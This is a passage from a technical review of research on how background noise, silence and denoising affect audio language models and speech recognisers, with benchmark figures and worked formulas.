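Multiple-choice scores don't show whether a model's output reflects that the recording is unintelligible, but its written reasoning can give some idea. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) told two models, Qwen2.5-Omni and a reasoning version of Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3, to reason step by step before answering. They added white noise at five signal-to-noise ratios from 20 dB down to -20 dB, where the noise has 100 times the power of the original sound. In another condition, they silenced the entire recording.

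A separate language model then compared each model's reasoning on the degraded audio with its reasoning on the clean audio. It rated the similarity from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). These are the averages over six sets of questions:

| Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at 20 dB | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Noise at -20 dB | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Complete silence | 3.1 | 2.8 |

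A low rating can be a good sign here, because a model's reasoning about a recording should change when nothing in it is audible. At -20 dB, Audio Flamingo 3 kept describing sounds, while Qwen2.5-Omni wrote in some of its reasoning that it could hear no signal. The two models differed in the same way when given silence.

The ratings for silence are the most informative because silence contains no trace of the original sound for a model to pick up. On MMAU, a broad test of audio understanding, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning about silence still got a rating of 3.65. Anything it shared with the reasoning about the real recording must have come from the question. Both models' ratings at -20 dB are almost the same as their ratings for silence, so the models probably got very little from the recordings at that level.

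The difference between the two models is modest, though. Qwen2.5-Omni got 3.39 for silence on MMAU, so its replies can't all have reported silence. The rating also can't distinguish a correct report of silence from a new invention, because both differ from the original reasoning. Counting the correct reports would be much more informative.

Invented reasoning can affect the answer. When Mousavi and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning, cut it short or replaced it with filler text, the final answers often changed. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning made almost no difference. So if a model's reasoning describes a dog that isn't in the recording, its answer will probably involve the dog.

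Both models kept their accuracy until about 0 dB and then lost it quickly. In *SEE*, agreement between clean and noisy answers started falling faster at around 10 dB. The decline may have come later here because four of the six question sets ask about an animal, a language, a speaker's gender or an emotion, and these questions need less exact detail than many others.

Mousavi and colleagues also removed either the speech or the background sounds from recordings that contained both. The answers moved further from the reference when the background sounds were missing. They suggest that a model can invent a plausible scene from the words more easily than it can work out the words from the scene. If so, when noise hides everything except the speech, the model could confidently describe places and events it has only inferred from the conversation.

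### Irrelevant audio and written problems

The language model still receives sound vectors from a silent recording, even though the replacement test uses silence to represent the absence of information. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) tested whether such vectors do harm when a task needs no audio.

They gave six open models written problems in arithmetic, school science and general knowledge. With each problem came five seconds of silence, five seconds of faint white noise, or a real sound such as rain or an animal call. Besides accuracy, they measured the influence rate, which is the share of problems where adding the audio turned a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one:

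$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{n_{\text{right} \to \text{wrong}} + n_{\text{wrong} \to \text{right}}}{N}$$

Phi-4 was one of the more sensitive models. On the science questions, its accuracy fell from 78.8% without audio to 76.3% with silence and 74.4% with noise. The influence rate for noise was 16.6%. These figures imply that noise changed about 10.5% of the answers from right to wrong and about 6.1% from wrong to right.

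The smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 billion parameters, lost at most 1.4 points on arithmetic and science. With silence, its arithmetic accuracy stayed at 79.2%, but 10% of its answers changed, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Random sampling can't explain this, because the software always picked the most probable token.

Any addition to the input, not just sound, might disrupt a model in this way. Li and colleagues added the sentence "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information" to the instructions. Even without audio, this lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's arithmetic score by 1.4 points, slightly more than any of the sounds did. But longer and louder audio did more damage than short and quiet audio, so extra input alone doesn't seem to be the whole cause.

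In the replacement test, Qwen2.5-Omni's score of 55.0% with silence may therefore slightly understate what it can do from the text alone. If so, the noisy recordings added less than 2.3 points. The understatement is probably small, since silence lowered the smaller version's score by no more than 0.2 points on either arithmetic or science.

The added instruction had mixed effects and was no reliable remedy. Voting worked better. Li and colleagues had the model generate eight answers with some randomness and took the most common one. This raised accuracy in every condition and lowered the influence rate, at the cost of generating eight answers instead of one. The table gives Phi-4's accuracy on the science questions:

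| Audio | One answer | Most common of eight | Gain from voting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 83.7% | 4.9 |
| Silence | 76.3% | 79.6% | 3.3 |
| White noise | 74.4% | 77.4% | 3.0 |
| Real sounds | 75.4% | 76.2% | 0.8 |

Voting helped most when there was no audio, so the loss caused by real sounds grew from 3.4 points to 7.5. Li and colleagues give voting results for two models and two subjects, and voting widened the gap between scores with and without audio in nine of the twelve comparisons. Voting makes the model better at the problems, but it doesn't remove the effect of the irrelevant audio. If the sound pushes most of the eight answers towards the same mistake, voting will select that mistake.

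### Questions about sounds that aren't there

Another way to test grounding is to ask about something the recording doesn't contain. In *AHa-Bench*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models, mostly with yes/no questions. They distinguish hallucinations about the audio's meaning, its acoustic properties, and the two combined. *HalluAudio* has similar questions, such as whether a clip contains a sound picked at random from other labels. Neither benchmark varies the noise level step by step, so their overall scores are of little use for judging the effect of noise.

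One directly relevant part of *HalluAudio* has 192 items that pair a recording containing no intelligible speech with the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Ten of the eleven models scored below 9%, including GPT-4o-Audio at 6.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.1%.

In one published example, the recording was white noise. GPT-4o-Audio produced a passage about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote "She asked if I had seen the movie." MiMo-Audio, a model from Xiaomi, wrote "Thank you for watching!", much like the stock phrases Whisper produces for audio without speech.

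But a model can score low without inventing speech nearly every time. In the same example, Kimi-Audio answered "I don't know" and an older model, Pengi, answered "static". Both replies appear among the errors, although "static" is a fair description of white noise. The one high score, Llama-Omni2's 99.9%, is also doubtful, because in the example the model replied that it had no access to the recording. If it usually replies this way to such questions, the score doesn't show that it can tell noise from speech.

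Refusals don't seem to depend much on whether the audio is usable, so a model that refuses often isn't necessarily good at recognising when it should. In *HalluAudio*, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused many answerable questions. For example, when asked whether two clearly audible speakers overlapped, it replied that it couldn't access audio files. Yet it invented a sentence for the white noise.

*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) checked the scoring of both benchmarks by having people judge 1,000 model responses from each. The judges found far fewer hallucinations than the original scoring, which had counted some replies as hallucinations when the model admitted uncertainty or corrected a misleading question.

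Their own benchmark, which accepts such replies, has 12,000 open questions about speech, music and everyday sounds. Many contain a false assumption. For example, a question might ask how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, hallucinated in 36.5% of its answers, and Qwen2.5-Omni in 36.1%. The questions are designed to invite mistakes, so these rates aren't typical of everyday use. The recordings have no added noise, so the results show that models often follow a question's wording even when the sound is clear enough to contradict it.

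### Subtracting the guess

If a model can guess from the text, one can measure the guess and subtract it. Soi and colleagues tested this idea, called audio-aware decoding, on eight open models. At each step the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the recording and once without it. The software then combines the two sets of scores:

$$\text{new score} = \gamma \times \text{score with audio} - \delta \times \text{score without audio}$$

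Suppose the correct answer is *Little Britain*, as in Luo and colleagues' example, and the weights are $\gamma = 2$ and $\delta = 1$. With the recording, the model gives *The Tonight Show* a score of 5 and *Little Britain* 4.5. Without it, the scores are 4 and 1, because *The Tonight Show* is the more obvious guess. (All of these numbers are invented.) The new scores are 6 and 8, so the model now answers *Little Britain*.

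The method lowered the overall hallucination rate in all eight models, but by very different amounts. Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 50.5% to 32.8%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's barely changed, from 36.1% to 35.9%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate fell from 37.2% to 25.2% on questions about the content of speech, but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% on questions about everyday sounds.

Heavy noise is likely to limit this approach, because the method can strengthen weak evidence in the recording but can't replace missing evidence. If the noise hides the answer completely, the scores with and without the recording will be nearly the same, and with the weights above, the subtraction returns the original guess.

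### Showing the model examples of noise

A different remedy is to get the model to claim less by putting examples of noise in the prompt, without changing the model. Huang, Zaman and Unoki (2026), in *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs*, built a library of two-second artificial noises, each with a deliberately vague description such as "continuous background noise". For every new recording, a separate audio encoder finds the three most similar noises, and the software puts them and their descriptions before the question. The examples are meant to show the model that a vague description is acceptable when nothing specific is audible.

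The team had Qwen2.5-Omni describe 1,000 clips of everyday sounds. A language model then compared each output with a human-checked description of the same clip and looked for unsupported details. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs with at least one unsupported detail.

| Examples in the prompt | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5% |
| Real recordings | 27.5% |
| Three noises, the same for every clip | 17.5% |
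| Three most similar noises | 17.0% |

Noise examples cut the rate of faulty descriptions by about a third, while examples of real recordings didn't help. Searching for similar noises prevented only about five more faulty descriptions in 1,000. Most of the benefit seems to come from the cautious tone of the examples.

The descriptions became more cautious. Huang and colleagues found that words for specific events became about 40% less frequent, and general acoustic words about 40% more frequent. This makes the lower hallucination rate hard to interpret, because the rate doesn't count omissions. A model that wrote "continuous background noise" for every clip would score close to 0%. Huang and colleagues also found the descriptions overly conservative when every clip came with the same noises. Their dataset lists the sound events in each clip, so one could check how many of the real events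 the model still mentions. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from saying less.

The team also removed clips that people described very differently, and they didn't vary the noise level. The method may help more on very noisy recordings, where caution is more often justified. But it could also make a model give up on sounds it would otherwise identify correctly.

### Does confidence fall as the noise rises?

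It would be convenient if a model became less confident whenever noise hid the answer, because software could then flag the doubtful cases. There is a simple reason why confidence may not behave like this. In the earlier "room fifty" example, the context makes "fifteen" four times as likely as "fifty". If a model weighs sound and context exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, its confidence changes as follows:

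| How much better the sound fits "fifty" | Preferred word | Probability of that word |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | fifty | 96% |
| 4 times | neither | 50% |
| 2 times | fifteen | 67% |
| No better | fifteen | 80% |

The model's confidence falls at first, while the sound and the context favor different words, then rises as the sound disappears and only the context is left. With no usable sound, the model would still be fairly confident, and in a sense rightly so, since "fifteen" is correct in four out of five such sentences. But its confidence would not be evidence of what this speaker said. A confidence threshold would therefore catch the moderately noisy cases and miss the noisiest ones.

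Soi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. One remedy they tested intervenes only when the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities (which is high when many tokens are about equally likely). It had little effect overall. Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination rate fell from 36.1% to 35.7%, and Kimi-Audio's rose from 50.5% to 51.3%. They conclude that uncertainty doesn't reliably separate unsupported claims from supported ones. That is plausible, but the remedy could instead have intervened at the right moments but made the wrong corrections. The test also used recordings without added noise, so it doesn't show how confidence changes with the SNR.

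*From Attention to Semantics* (2026) proposes a detector that checks whether the audio the model attended to supports the sound event in its answer. The paper compares this detector with perplexity and entropy, which measure the model's confidence, on three models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. One of the two test sets has an SNR of 30 dB, which is nearly clean, so the detector could succeed there and still fail in heavy noise.

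A cruder check would be to ask every question again with silence instead of the recording and distrust any answer that stays the same. This would reject more than three quarters of the correct answers in Luo and colleagues' test at -10 dB, where the model answered 688 questions correctly with the noisy recordings and got 531 of those right with silence too.

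## Does cleaning the audio first help?

In most recent tests, removing noise from a recording before giving it to the model made transcripts worse, sometimes tripling the error rate. This step, called speech enhancement or denoising, needs no change to the model and usually improves scores on measures of sound quality. It has helped transcription mainly when engineers mixed some of the noisy original back in, or when the denoiser had more input than a single recording.

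### How a denoiser works

MetricGAN+, a widely used denoiser, starts by computing a spectrogram of the noisy recording. Each cell has a magnitude $|X|$ and a phase $\theta$, which is the wave's position in its cycle. A neural network then estimates a mask $M$, with one number per cell, close to 1 where speech dominates and close to 0 where noise does. The software multiplies the magnitudes by the mask, keeps the noisy phase and turns the result back into a waveform:

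$$\hat{S} = M \cdot |X| \cdot e^{i\theta}$$

The mask scales everything in a cell by the same factor, so it can't take out the noise and leave the speech. The Wiener filter, a classical rule for choosing the mask, shows what this costs:

$$M = \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{speech}} + P_{\text{noise}}}$$

If the noise in a cell has nine times the power of the speech, $M$ is 0.1, and both the noise and the speech in that cell shrink to a tenth of their amplitude. Strong vowels come through almost intact, but a quiet "f" or "s" largely disappears.

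Denoising did more good than harm for older recognisers. They were trained on clean speech, and denoising made noisy recordings more like their training data. Chondhekar and colleagues trace the habit of denoising first to the period of these older recognisers. Whisper, by contrast, was trained on web audio that included plenty of noise.

### Tests with speech recognisers

Chondhekar and colleagues work at EkaCare, an Indian health technology company, and they tested whether the habit still makes sense. They took 500 recordings of mock medical consultations and added hospital background noise, short noises such as beeps and slamming doors, or white noise, each at three levels. With the originals, that made ten conditions. Four recognisers transcribed every recording with and without MetricGAN+. The denoiser raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. The table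 gives semantic WER, in percent, for two of the conditions:

| Recogniser | Background noise at 10 dB | Same, denoised | Strongest white noise | Same, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 51.1 |
| Parakeet (Nvidia) | 10.9 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 57.8 |
| Parrotlet-a (EkaCare) | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 22.5 |

Even on the originals, with no noise added, MetricGAN+ raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

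The 40 losses all come from the same 500 recordings and the same denoiser, so they aren't independent evidence. In five of the ten conditions, the added noise was at 30 dB or weaker, or there was none, so the denoiser had almost nothing to remove. The conditions in the table are a fairer test, and denoising made the results worse there too. However, none of the hospital noise was louder than 10 dB, and the speakers were EkaCare employees acting out consultations. EkaCare also built Parrotlet-a, which had the lowest error rate in every condition. This is a reason to be careful about the ranking of the recognisers, but less so about the effect of denoising, which also harmed Parrotlet-a.

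The choice of denoiser matters more. Huo, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition*, ran six denoisers in front of Whisper-large-v3, on 1,648 noisy recordings between -7.5 and 17.5 dB. PESQ is a standard estimate of how good a recording sounds to people:

| Denoiser | PESQ (higher is better) | Whisper's WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 6.5% |
| MossFormerGAN | 2.95 | 6.1% |
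| FRCRN | 2.73 | 6.8% |
| MeanFlowSE | 2.43 | 8.3% |
| FlowSE | 2.65 | 8.8% |
| MetricGAN+ | 2.77 | 10.6% |
| Simple magnitude mask | 2.12 | 12.1% |

All six denoisers improved the sound, but only MossFormerGAN lowered the WER, and by just half a point. MetricGAN+ had the second-best sound quality but the second-worst WER. This may be partly because its developers trained it to maximise PESQ. The EkaCare study therefore seems right that most denoisers make transcription worse, but it probably overstates how much damage a good one does.

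### SAM-Audio and Whisper

Newer systems can isolate any sound that a user describes. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) tested one of them, Meta's SAM-Audio, on 824 noisy English recordings and 929 clips from Bengali travel videos. They gave it the prompt "speech" and passed the output to five sizes of Whisper. SAM-Audio brought 72% of the English recordings closer to the clean originals, as measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, but word error rate rose for every size of Whisper in both languages.

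Not all ten comparisons are informative. Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 119% on the English recordings before any cleaning, while the much smaller Whisper-base had 10.5%. The largest model shouldn't do that badly on speech that the base model transcribes well, so a wrong setting seems likely. The "small" size had the same problem. On the Bengali clips, all sizes except large-v3 started above 100%, and a transcript that is already useless can't show much about denoising. Four comparisons remain:

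| Whisper size and language | Original | After SAM-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny, English | 16.1% | 26.6% |
| Base, English | 10.5% | 21.7% |
| Medium, English | 18.7% | 27.4% |
| Large-v3, Bengali | 65.8% | 77.4% |

The increases are all between 9 and 12 points, consistent enough to take seriously. But Islam and colleagues could run only the smallest version of SAM-Audio, and they switched off the step that generates several candidates and picks the best, so the full system may do less harm.

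### Changed requests

A transcript can have a higher WER without changing what the speaker seems to want. Fela and Mowlaee (2026), in *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, measured how often the apparent request changes, using 2,974 recordings of people giving commands to a voice assistant. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed each command, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sorted the transcript into one of 77 types of request. Their main score is the share of commands sorted into a different type than their clean versions.

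Cleaning recordings that had noise at 10 dB with MetricGAN+, a speech enhancement model, raised the share of requests that were changed from 13.5% to 31.8%. "Recommend a movie for me" became "Thank you", which is also the phrase Whisper most often makes up when nobody is speaking. "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" became "This is a caption for Justin."

Because agreement doesn't measure whether an answer is right, Fela and Mowlaee also compared the answers with the correct labels. Noise changed 6.0% of the answers from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of 4.2 points. With MetricGAN+, 18.9% went from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, a net loss of 16.4 points. Nearly half of the requests that became wrong after denoising were assigned to two catch-all classes, one for greetings and one for odd remarks. Apparently, the denoiser had removed the words that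 identified the request, and Whisper had replaced them with other fluent text.

### Denoisers in front of an audio language model

For *RSA-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues put four denoisers in front of audio language models. DeepFilterNet and RNNoise use neural networks. The program noisereduce silences whatever falls below a threshold in each frequency band, and the fourth method uses wavelets, a different way of splitting up a signal. These are Qwen2-Audio's results, in percent, with four classroom sounds:

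| Denoiser | WER | Arithmetic | Questions about a passage | Instructions | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 26 | 72.5 | 29.6 | 33.7 |
| Wavelets | 30.6 | 14 | 65.2 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepFilterNet | 32.6 | 18 | 72.7 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| RNNoise | 36.5 | 16 | 70.5 | 25.4 | 31.1 |
| noisereduce | 55.7 | 4 | 63.8 | 8.4 | 25.8 |

All four denoising methods at least doubled the word error rate (WER). Zhang and colleagues conclude that traditional methods do more damage than neural ones, and the noisereduce result is consistent with that. But the wavelet method, also traditional, had the lowest WER of the four. The neural denoisers did better on the other tasks.

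Denoising improved some scores. With one classroom sound, DeepFilterNet raised the score on questions about a passage from 78.7% to 81.3%. Clean audio scored only 79.9%, so at least part of the gain must have come from something other than recovered speech, perhaps variation in the judge's ratings. A few instruction and emotion scores also rose, all by less than two points. These gains are too small to recommend denoising for these tasks.

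Classroom noise is also hard to remove because coughs and keystrokes come and go, while the version of noisereduce in this test is designed for steady noise. Denoising can also damage the speech between these sounds, which the model would probably have transcribed correctly otherwise. Denoising might work better on steady rain, which the test didn't include.

### Tolerance of noise or damage from processing?

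Chondhekar and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is that modern recognisers have learned to handle noise, so denoising helps them little and may remove details they use. The other is that denoising leaves artefacts, unnatural traces that are rare in the training data. The EkaCare study doesn't test either explanation, but other experiments do.

Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How bad are artifacts?*, found a way to measure artefacts separately. They treat the clean speech and the noise as two long lists of numbers, **s** and **n**. Adding the two lists together, each at any volume, gives a sound that could occur naturally. An artefact is whatever remains in the denoised signal that no such combination can reproduce. (The full calculation also allows for short delays.) The denoised signal then has three parts:

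$$\hat{\mathbf{s}} = \mathbf{s}_{\text{target}} + \mathbf{e}_{\text{noise}} + \mathbf{e}_{\text{artefact}}$$

Cleaned audio contains the speech, leftover noise and artefacts, which are distortions added by the cleaning. Because the researchers had the clean speech and the noise, they could raise or lower the leftover noise and the artefacts separately, then give the result to a recogniser trained on noisy speech. Reducing the artefacts lowered the word error rate a great deal, while reducing the leftover noise made little difference. This is strong evidence that the cleaning process causes most of the harm, at least for a recogniser used to noise.

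Here, "artefact" includes missing speech as well as added clicks or warbles. If a denoiser deletes a quiet "s" but leaves the vowels alone, no fixed combination of speech and noise can reproduce the result, so the missing "s" counts as an artefact. The experiment therefore can't distinguish sounds that a denoiser adds from speech that it removes.

The same analysis leads to a simple repair, which is to add some of the noisy original **y** back to the denoised signal. Since **y** is just speech plus noise, it contains no artefact. The artefact stays the same size while the natural part of the signal, **p**, grows:

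$$\lVert \mathbf{p} + \omega\mathbf{y} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert^2 + 2\omega\langle \mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y} \rangle + \omega^2 \lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert^2$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much of the original to add. If the denoised signal and the original are positively correlated, as they almost always are with a working denoiser, the right-hand side is larger than $\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert^2$. The artefact then makes up a smaller share of the total, but the mix contains more noise. On real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, remixing cut the WER by about a fifth, and the exact weight mattered little.

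Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024) give fuller numbers for simulated recordings at 0 dB in *Rethinking Processing Distortions*. The recogniser had a WER of 15.9% on the noisy recordings, 16.6% after denoising and 13.0% after remixing. Its WER on clean speech was 4.4%, so remixing closed about a quarter of the gap between noisy and clean speech. They also trained a denoiser to avoid artefacts even if more noise got through, and it reached 13.0% without remixing. On recordings with a second, quieter speaker, this denoiser lowered the WER from 20.4% to 14.9%, while an ordinary one lowered it only to 19.6%.

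Training the denoiser together with the recogniser has a similar effect. Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *How does end-to-end speech recognition training impact speech enhancement artifacts?*, found that joint training reduces artefacts and leaves more noise in the signal, although the training objective did not explicitly call for that trade-off.

Artefacts can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same denoised audio can help one recogniser and not another. Huo and colleagues gave identical recordings, denoised with FRCRN, to Whisper and to wav2vec 2.0. They also varied the strength of the denoising by raising the mask to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

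$$M_{\alpha} = M^{\alpha}$$

A mask value of 0.1 cuts the amplitude in a cell to 10% at $\alpha = 1$, but only to 56% at $\alpha = 0.25$.

| Recogniser | No denoising | Best strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 17.1% | 10.2% ($\alpha$ = 0.85) | 10.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 6.4% | 5.6% ($\alpha$ = 0.25) | 6.5% |

Full denoising cut wav2vec 2.0's errors by more than a third but didn't reduce Whisper's total. Denoising probably prevents some errors by removing noise and causes others by damaging speech. Noise causes fewer of Whisper's errors to begin with, so the damage cancels the benefit sooner. Lighter denoising still helped Whisper a little, but Huo and colleagues chose the strength that worked best on the test recordings themselves, so the gain in practice would probably be somewhat smaller.

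Denoising can also hurt a recogniser that tolerates noise poorly. When Fela and Mowlaee repeated their test with a version of wav2vec 2.0, noise changed 35.2% of the requests, far more than with Whisper. Cleaning the audio with the denoiser MetricGAN+ raised the figure to 47.4%.

### Focus-Then-Listen

*Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for denoising audio before it reaches an audio language model. It starts from the idea that what counts as noise depends on the question. When a user asks what vehicles are passing, for example, the speech is noise and the traffic is not.

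Their system first separates a recording into a speech track and a track with everything else. A text-only language model, the router, then reads the user's question and decides whether it concerns speech, other sounds or both. If it concerns both, the audio language model receives the original recording. Otherwise it receives a blend of the chosen track and the original:

$$\text{input} = w \times \text{chosen track} + (1 - w) \times \text{original}$$

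The weight $w$ is 0.5 for speech and 0.9 for other sounds. The half-and-half blend for speech is essentially Iwamoto and colleagues' remixing, and it turns out to be essential. These are word error rates at -10 dB:

| Model | Original | Speech track only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 27.5% | 37.5% | 25.4% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 31.7% | 44.4% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 20.4% | 29.1% | 18.6% |

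The separated speech alone made all three models worse, as in the other studies. The blend lowered WER by 2 to 3 points, but it made almost no difference at 10 dB because the models already had a WER between 2% and 4%. Yin and colleagues chose the weights using the same benchmark, so these small gains may be slightly overstated.

The benefit was larger for questions about other sounds. When speech and other sounds were equally loud, Fun-Audio-Chat's score for naming the sound events, measured as mean average precision (100% is perfect), rose from 17.5% to 27.9%. When the speech was 10 dB louder than the sounds, Qwen3-Omni's score rose from 31.3% to 37.3%, and the separated track alone did just as well. Naming a dog or a siren takes little exact detail, so a model can still do it when the signal is somewhat damaged.

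The results also depend on the separator. SAM-Audio raised Audio Flamingo 3's WER at -10 dB from 27.5% to 28.7%, even with half of the original audio mixed back in. SE-Mamba, a speech denoiser, lowered it to 23.8%. That was better than the result with Yin and colleagues' own separator, even though theirs scored slightly higher on separation quality. In one example, their separator weakened the lowest frequencies of the voice, and the model misheard a word or so. Adding back half of the original audio restored those frequencies, and the transcript was perfect.

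The router is the weakest part of the system. On 130 harder questions about non-speech sounds, Qwen3-8B always chose the original recording, so the system had no effect. ChatGPT 5.2 made the right choice for 48% of the questions. With ChatGPT 5.2 as the router, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at -10 dB rose from 34.6% to 38.5%, only five more correct answers. Giving the system the right choice every time didn't raise accuracy further. For questions about speech at 10 dB, the gain was one correct answer. The evidence that this method helps is fairly good for transcripts and sound labels but weak for reasoning.

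Blending also works on the sound vectors inside a model. In *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to lower Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 23.1% to 14.8%.

### When cleaning pays

Denoising a single recording is most likely to help when the noise is heavy, the denoiser is gentle and some of the original audio is kept in the mix. With a current recogniser and speech at least 10 dB louder than the noise, denoising offers little benefit and often risks making the results much worse.

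Gerazov, Politi and Bratières (2025), in *Arabic ASR on the SADA Large-Scale Arabic Speech Corpus with Transformer-Based Models*, looked for the point where denoising starts to help. They retrained an existing speech recogniser on clean speech from Saudi television and tested it on noisy recordings from the same collection. On average, the denoising tool noisereduce made the transcripts worse, raising the word error rate (WER) from 61.0% to 64.5%. It helped only on recordings where the recogniser had originally got more than half of the characters wrong. Part of that pattern may be regression to the mean, because recordings picked for a very bad first result tend to do better on any second try. When the team estimated the noise directly, they found almost no correlation (0.03) between the noise and the benefit of denoising.

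Retraining the recogniser on denoised speech removes most of the penalty, because the artefacts are no longer unfamiliar. In the same study, a recogniser trained and tested on denoised recordings had a WER of 59.1%, compared with 59.0% for one trained and tested on the noisy recordings, so denoising gave no benefit. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) similarly found that retraining Whisper helped far more than enhancement did for people with impaired speech. Developers who can't retrain the recogniser can instead train the denoiser to suit it. In *Purification Before Fusion* (2026), a denoiser gave better results at -5 dB when its training also rewarded output that Whisper's encoder represents in the same way as clean speech. That system also used video of the speaker, so the result may not apply to sound alone.

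The case for cleaning is much stronger when the software has extra information about the noise. In a video call, the microphone often picks up the other person's voice from the loudspeaker. Fela and Mowlaee simulated this with echoes at least as loud as the user, and 83.6% of the requests changed, because Whisper often transcribed the wrong person. An echo canceller receives the loudspeaker signal separately and uses it to identify what to remove. With one in place, 40.4% of the requests still changed.

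Several microphones also provide extra information, because sound from different directions reaches them at slightly different times. Iwamoto and colleagues point out that cleaning audio with this information has long been known to improve recognition. This method filters the microphones' signals and adds them together, so its output is still a natural mixture of speech and noise, with few of the artefacts that a mask creates. Cutting out stretches without speech is also safer than denoising, because it leaves the remaining speech untouched.

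Sound quality scores are a poor guide to whether a denoiser will help. Among recordings processed the same way, Fela and Mowlaee found that the quality score PESQ was at best weakly related to which requests changed. Huo and colleagues recommend trying several denoising strengths on a small set of transcribed recordings, and repeating the test whenever the recogniser, the denoiser or the kind of noise changes. Some developers may already be denoising without having chosen to. Chondhekar and colleagues note that computer operating systems often suppress noise by default, before a medical scribe or any other program receives the sound.

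## Can the effect of noise be removed inside the model?

Denoisers change the recording before the model receives it, and they often remove speech along with the noise. Another approach leaves the recording unchanged and corrects the vectors that the model computes from it. Researchers have used this approach with considerable success to stop Whisper from writing text when nobody is speaking, but so far it has recovered very little of the speech that noise covers.

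### Signal Embedding Energy

An encoder is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the vectors from the layer below into new ones, called activations. In *SEE*, Zhang and colleagues propose a score, Signal Embedding Energy (SEE), for how much of these activations comes from noise. Computing it requires some clean requests and some recordings of noise alone, and their tests used 50 noise segments.

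The calculation starts by averaging the activations $\mathbf{A}_{\ell}$ of layer $\ell$ over the $T$ time steps of a recording $x$, so that recordings of any length give one vector:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\ell}(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{A}_{\ell}(x)_t$$

The averages for the clean requests become the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{S}_{\ell}$, and those for the noise recordings become the rows of $\mathbf{N}_{\ell}$. Two numbers then describe how the matrices differ at each layer. One is the size of their difference, and the other is the cosine between them when each is written out as a single long vector:

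$$M_{\ell} = \lVert \mathbf{S}_{\ell} - \mathbf{N}_{\ell} \rVert \qquad D_{\ell} = \cos(\mathbf{S}_{\ell}, \mathbf{N}_{\ell})$$

Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest layer where both numbers exceed their average over all layers, then keep that layer and every later one. The first layer kept is 23 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 18 in MiniCPM-o and 27 in Step-Audio 2 mini. The rule is a little odd, because a high cosine means that speech and noise point in similar directions. It may mostly favour layers with large activations.

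Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in each matrix. It returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the rows' squared length lies along each one, and the weakest are dropped. A noise direction $\mathbf{v}$ stays only if it is nearly at right angles to every main speech direction $\mathbf{u}_k$:

$$\max_k \left| \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_k) \right| < 0.1$$

These remaining noise directions form the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{Q}_{\ell}$. SEE is the share of the activation energy, meaning squared length, that lies along them:

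$$\text{SEE}_{\ell}(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert \mathbf{A}_{\ell}(x)_t \, \mathbf{Q}_{\ell} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{A}_{\ell}(x)_t \rVert^2}$$

The final score is the average over the chosen layers.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Clean requests average (4, 0) and (6, 0), and noise recordings average (0, 2) and (0, 3). The speech direction is (1, 0) and the noise direction is (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, so the noise direction stays. If a noisy request has the activation (4, 3), its energy is 16 + 9 = 25. Of that, 9 lies along the noise direction, so SEE is 9/25, or 0.36. An activation of (5, 0) would have an SEE of zero.

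If the noise pointed along (0.6, 0.8) instead, its cosine with the speech direction would be 0.6, and the rule would discard it. SEE may therefore miss part of the noise that most resembles speech, such as other voices. The limit of 0.1 is also less strict than it looks, because Whisper-large-v3's encoder uses vectors of 1,280 numbers, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of only about 0.03.

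Some of the published scores are above 11, although a share of energy can't exceed 1. The scores may be percentages, or the software may scale them in a way that the formula leaves out.

### What a correlation over seven noise levels can prove

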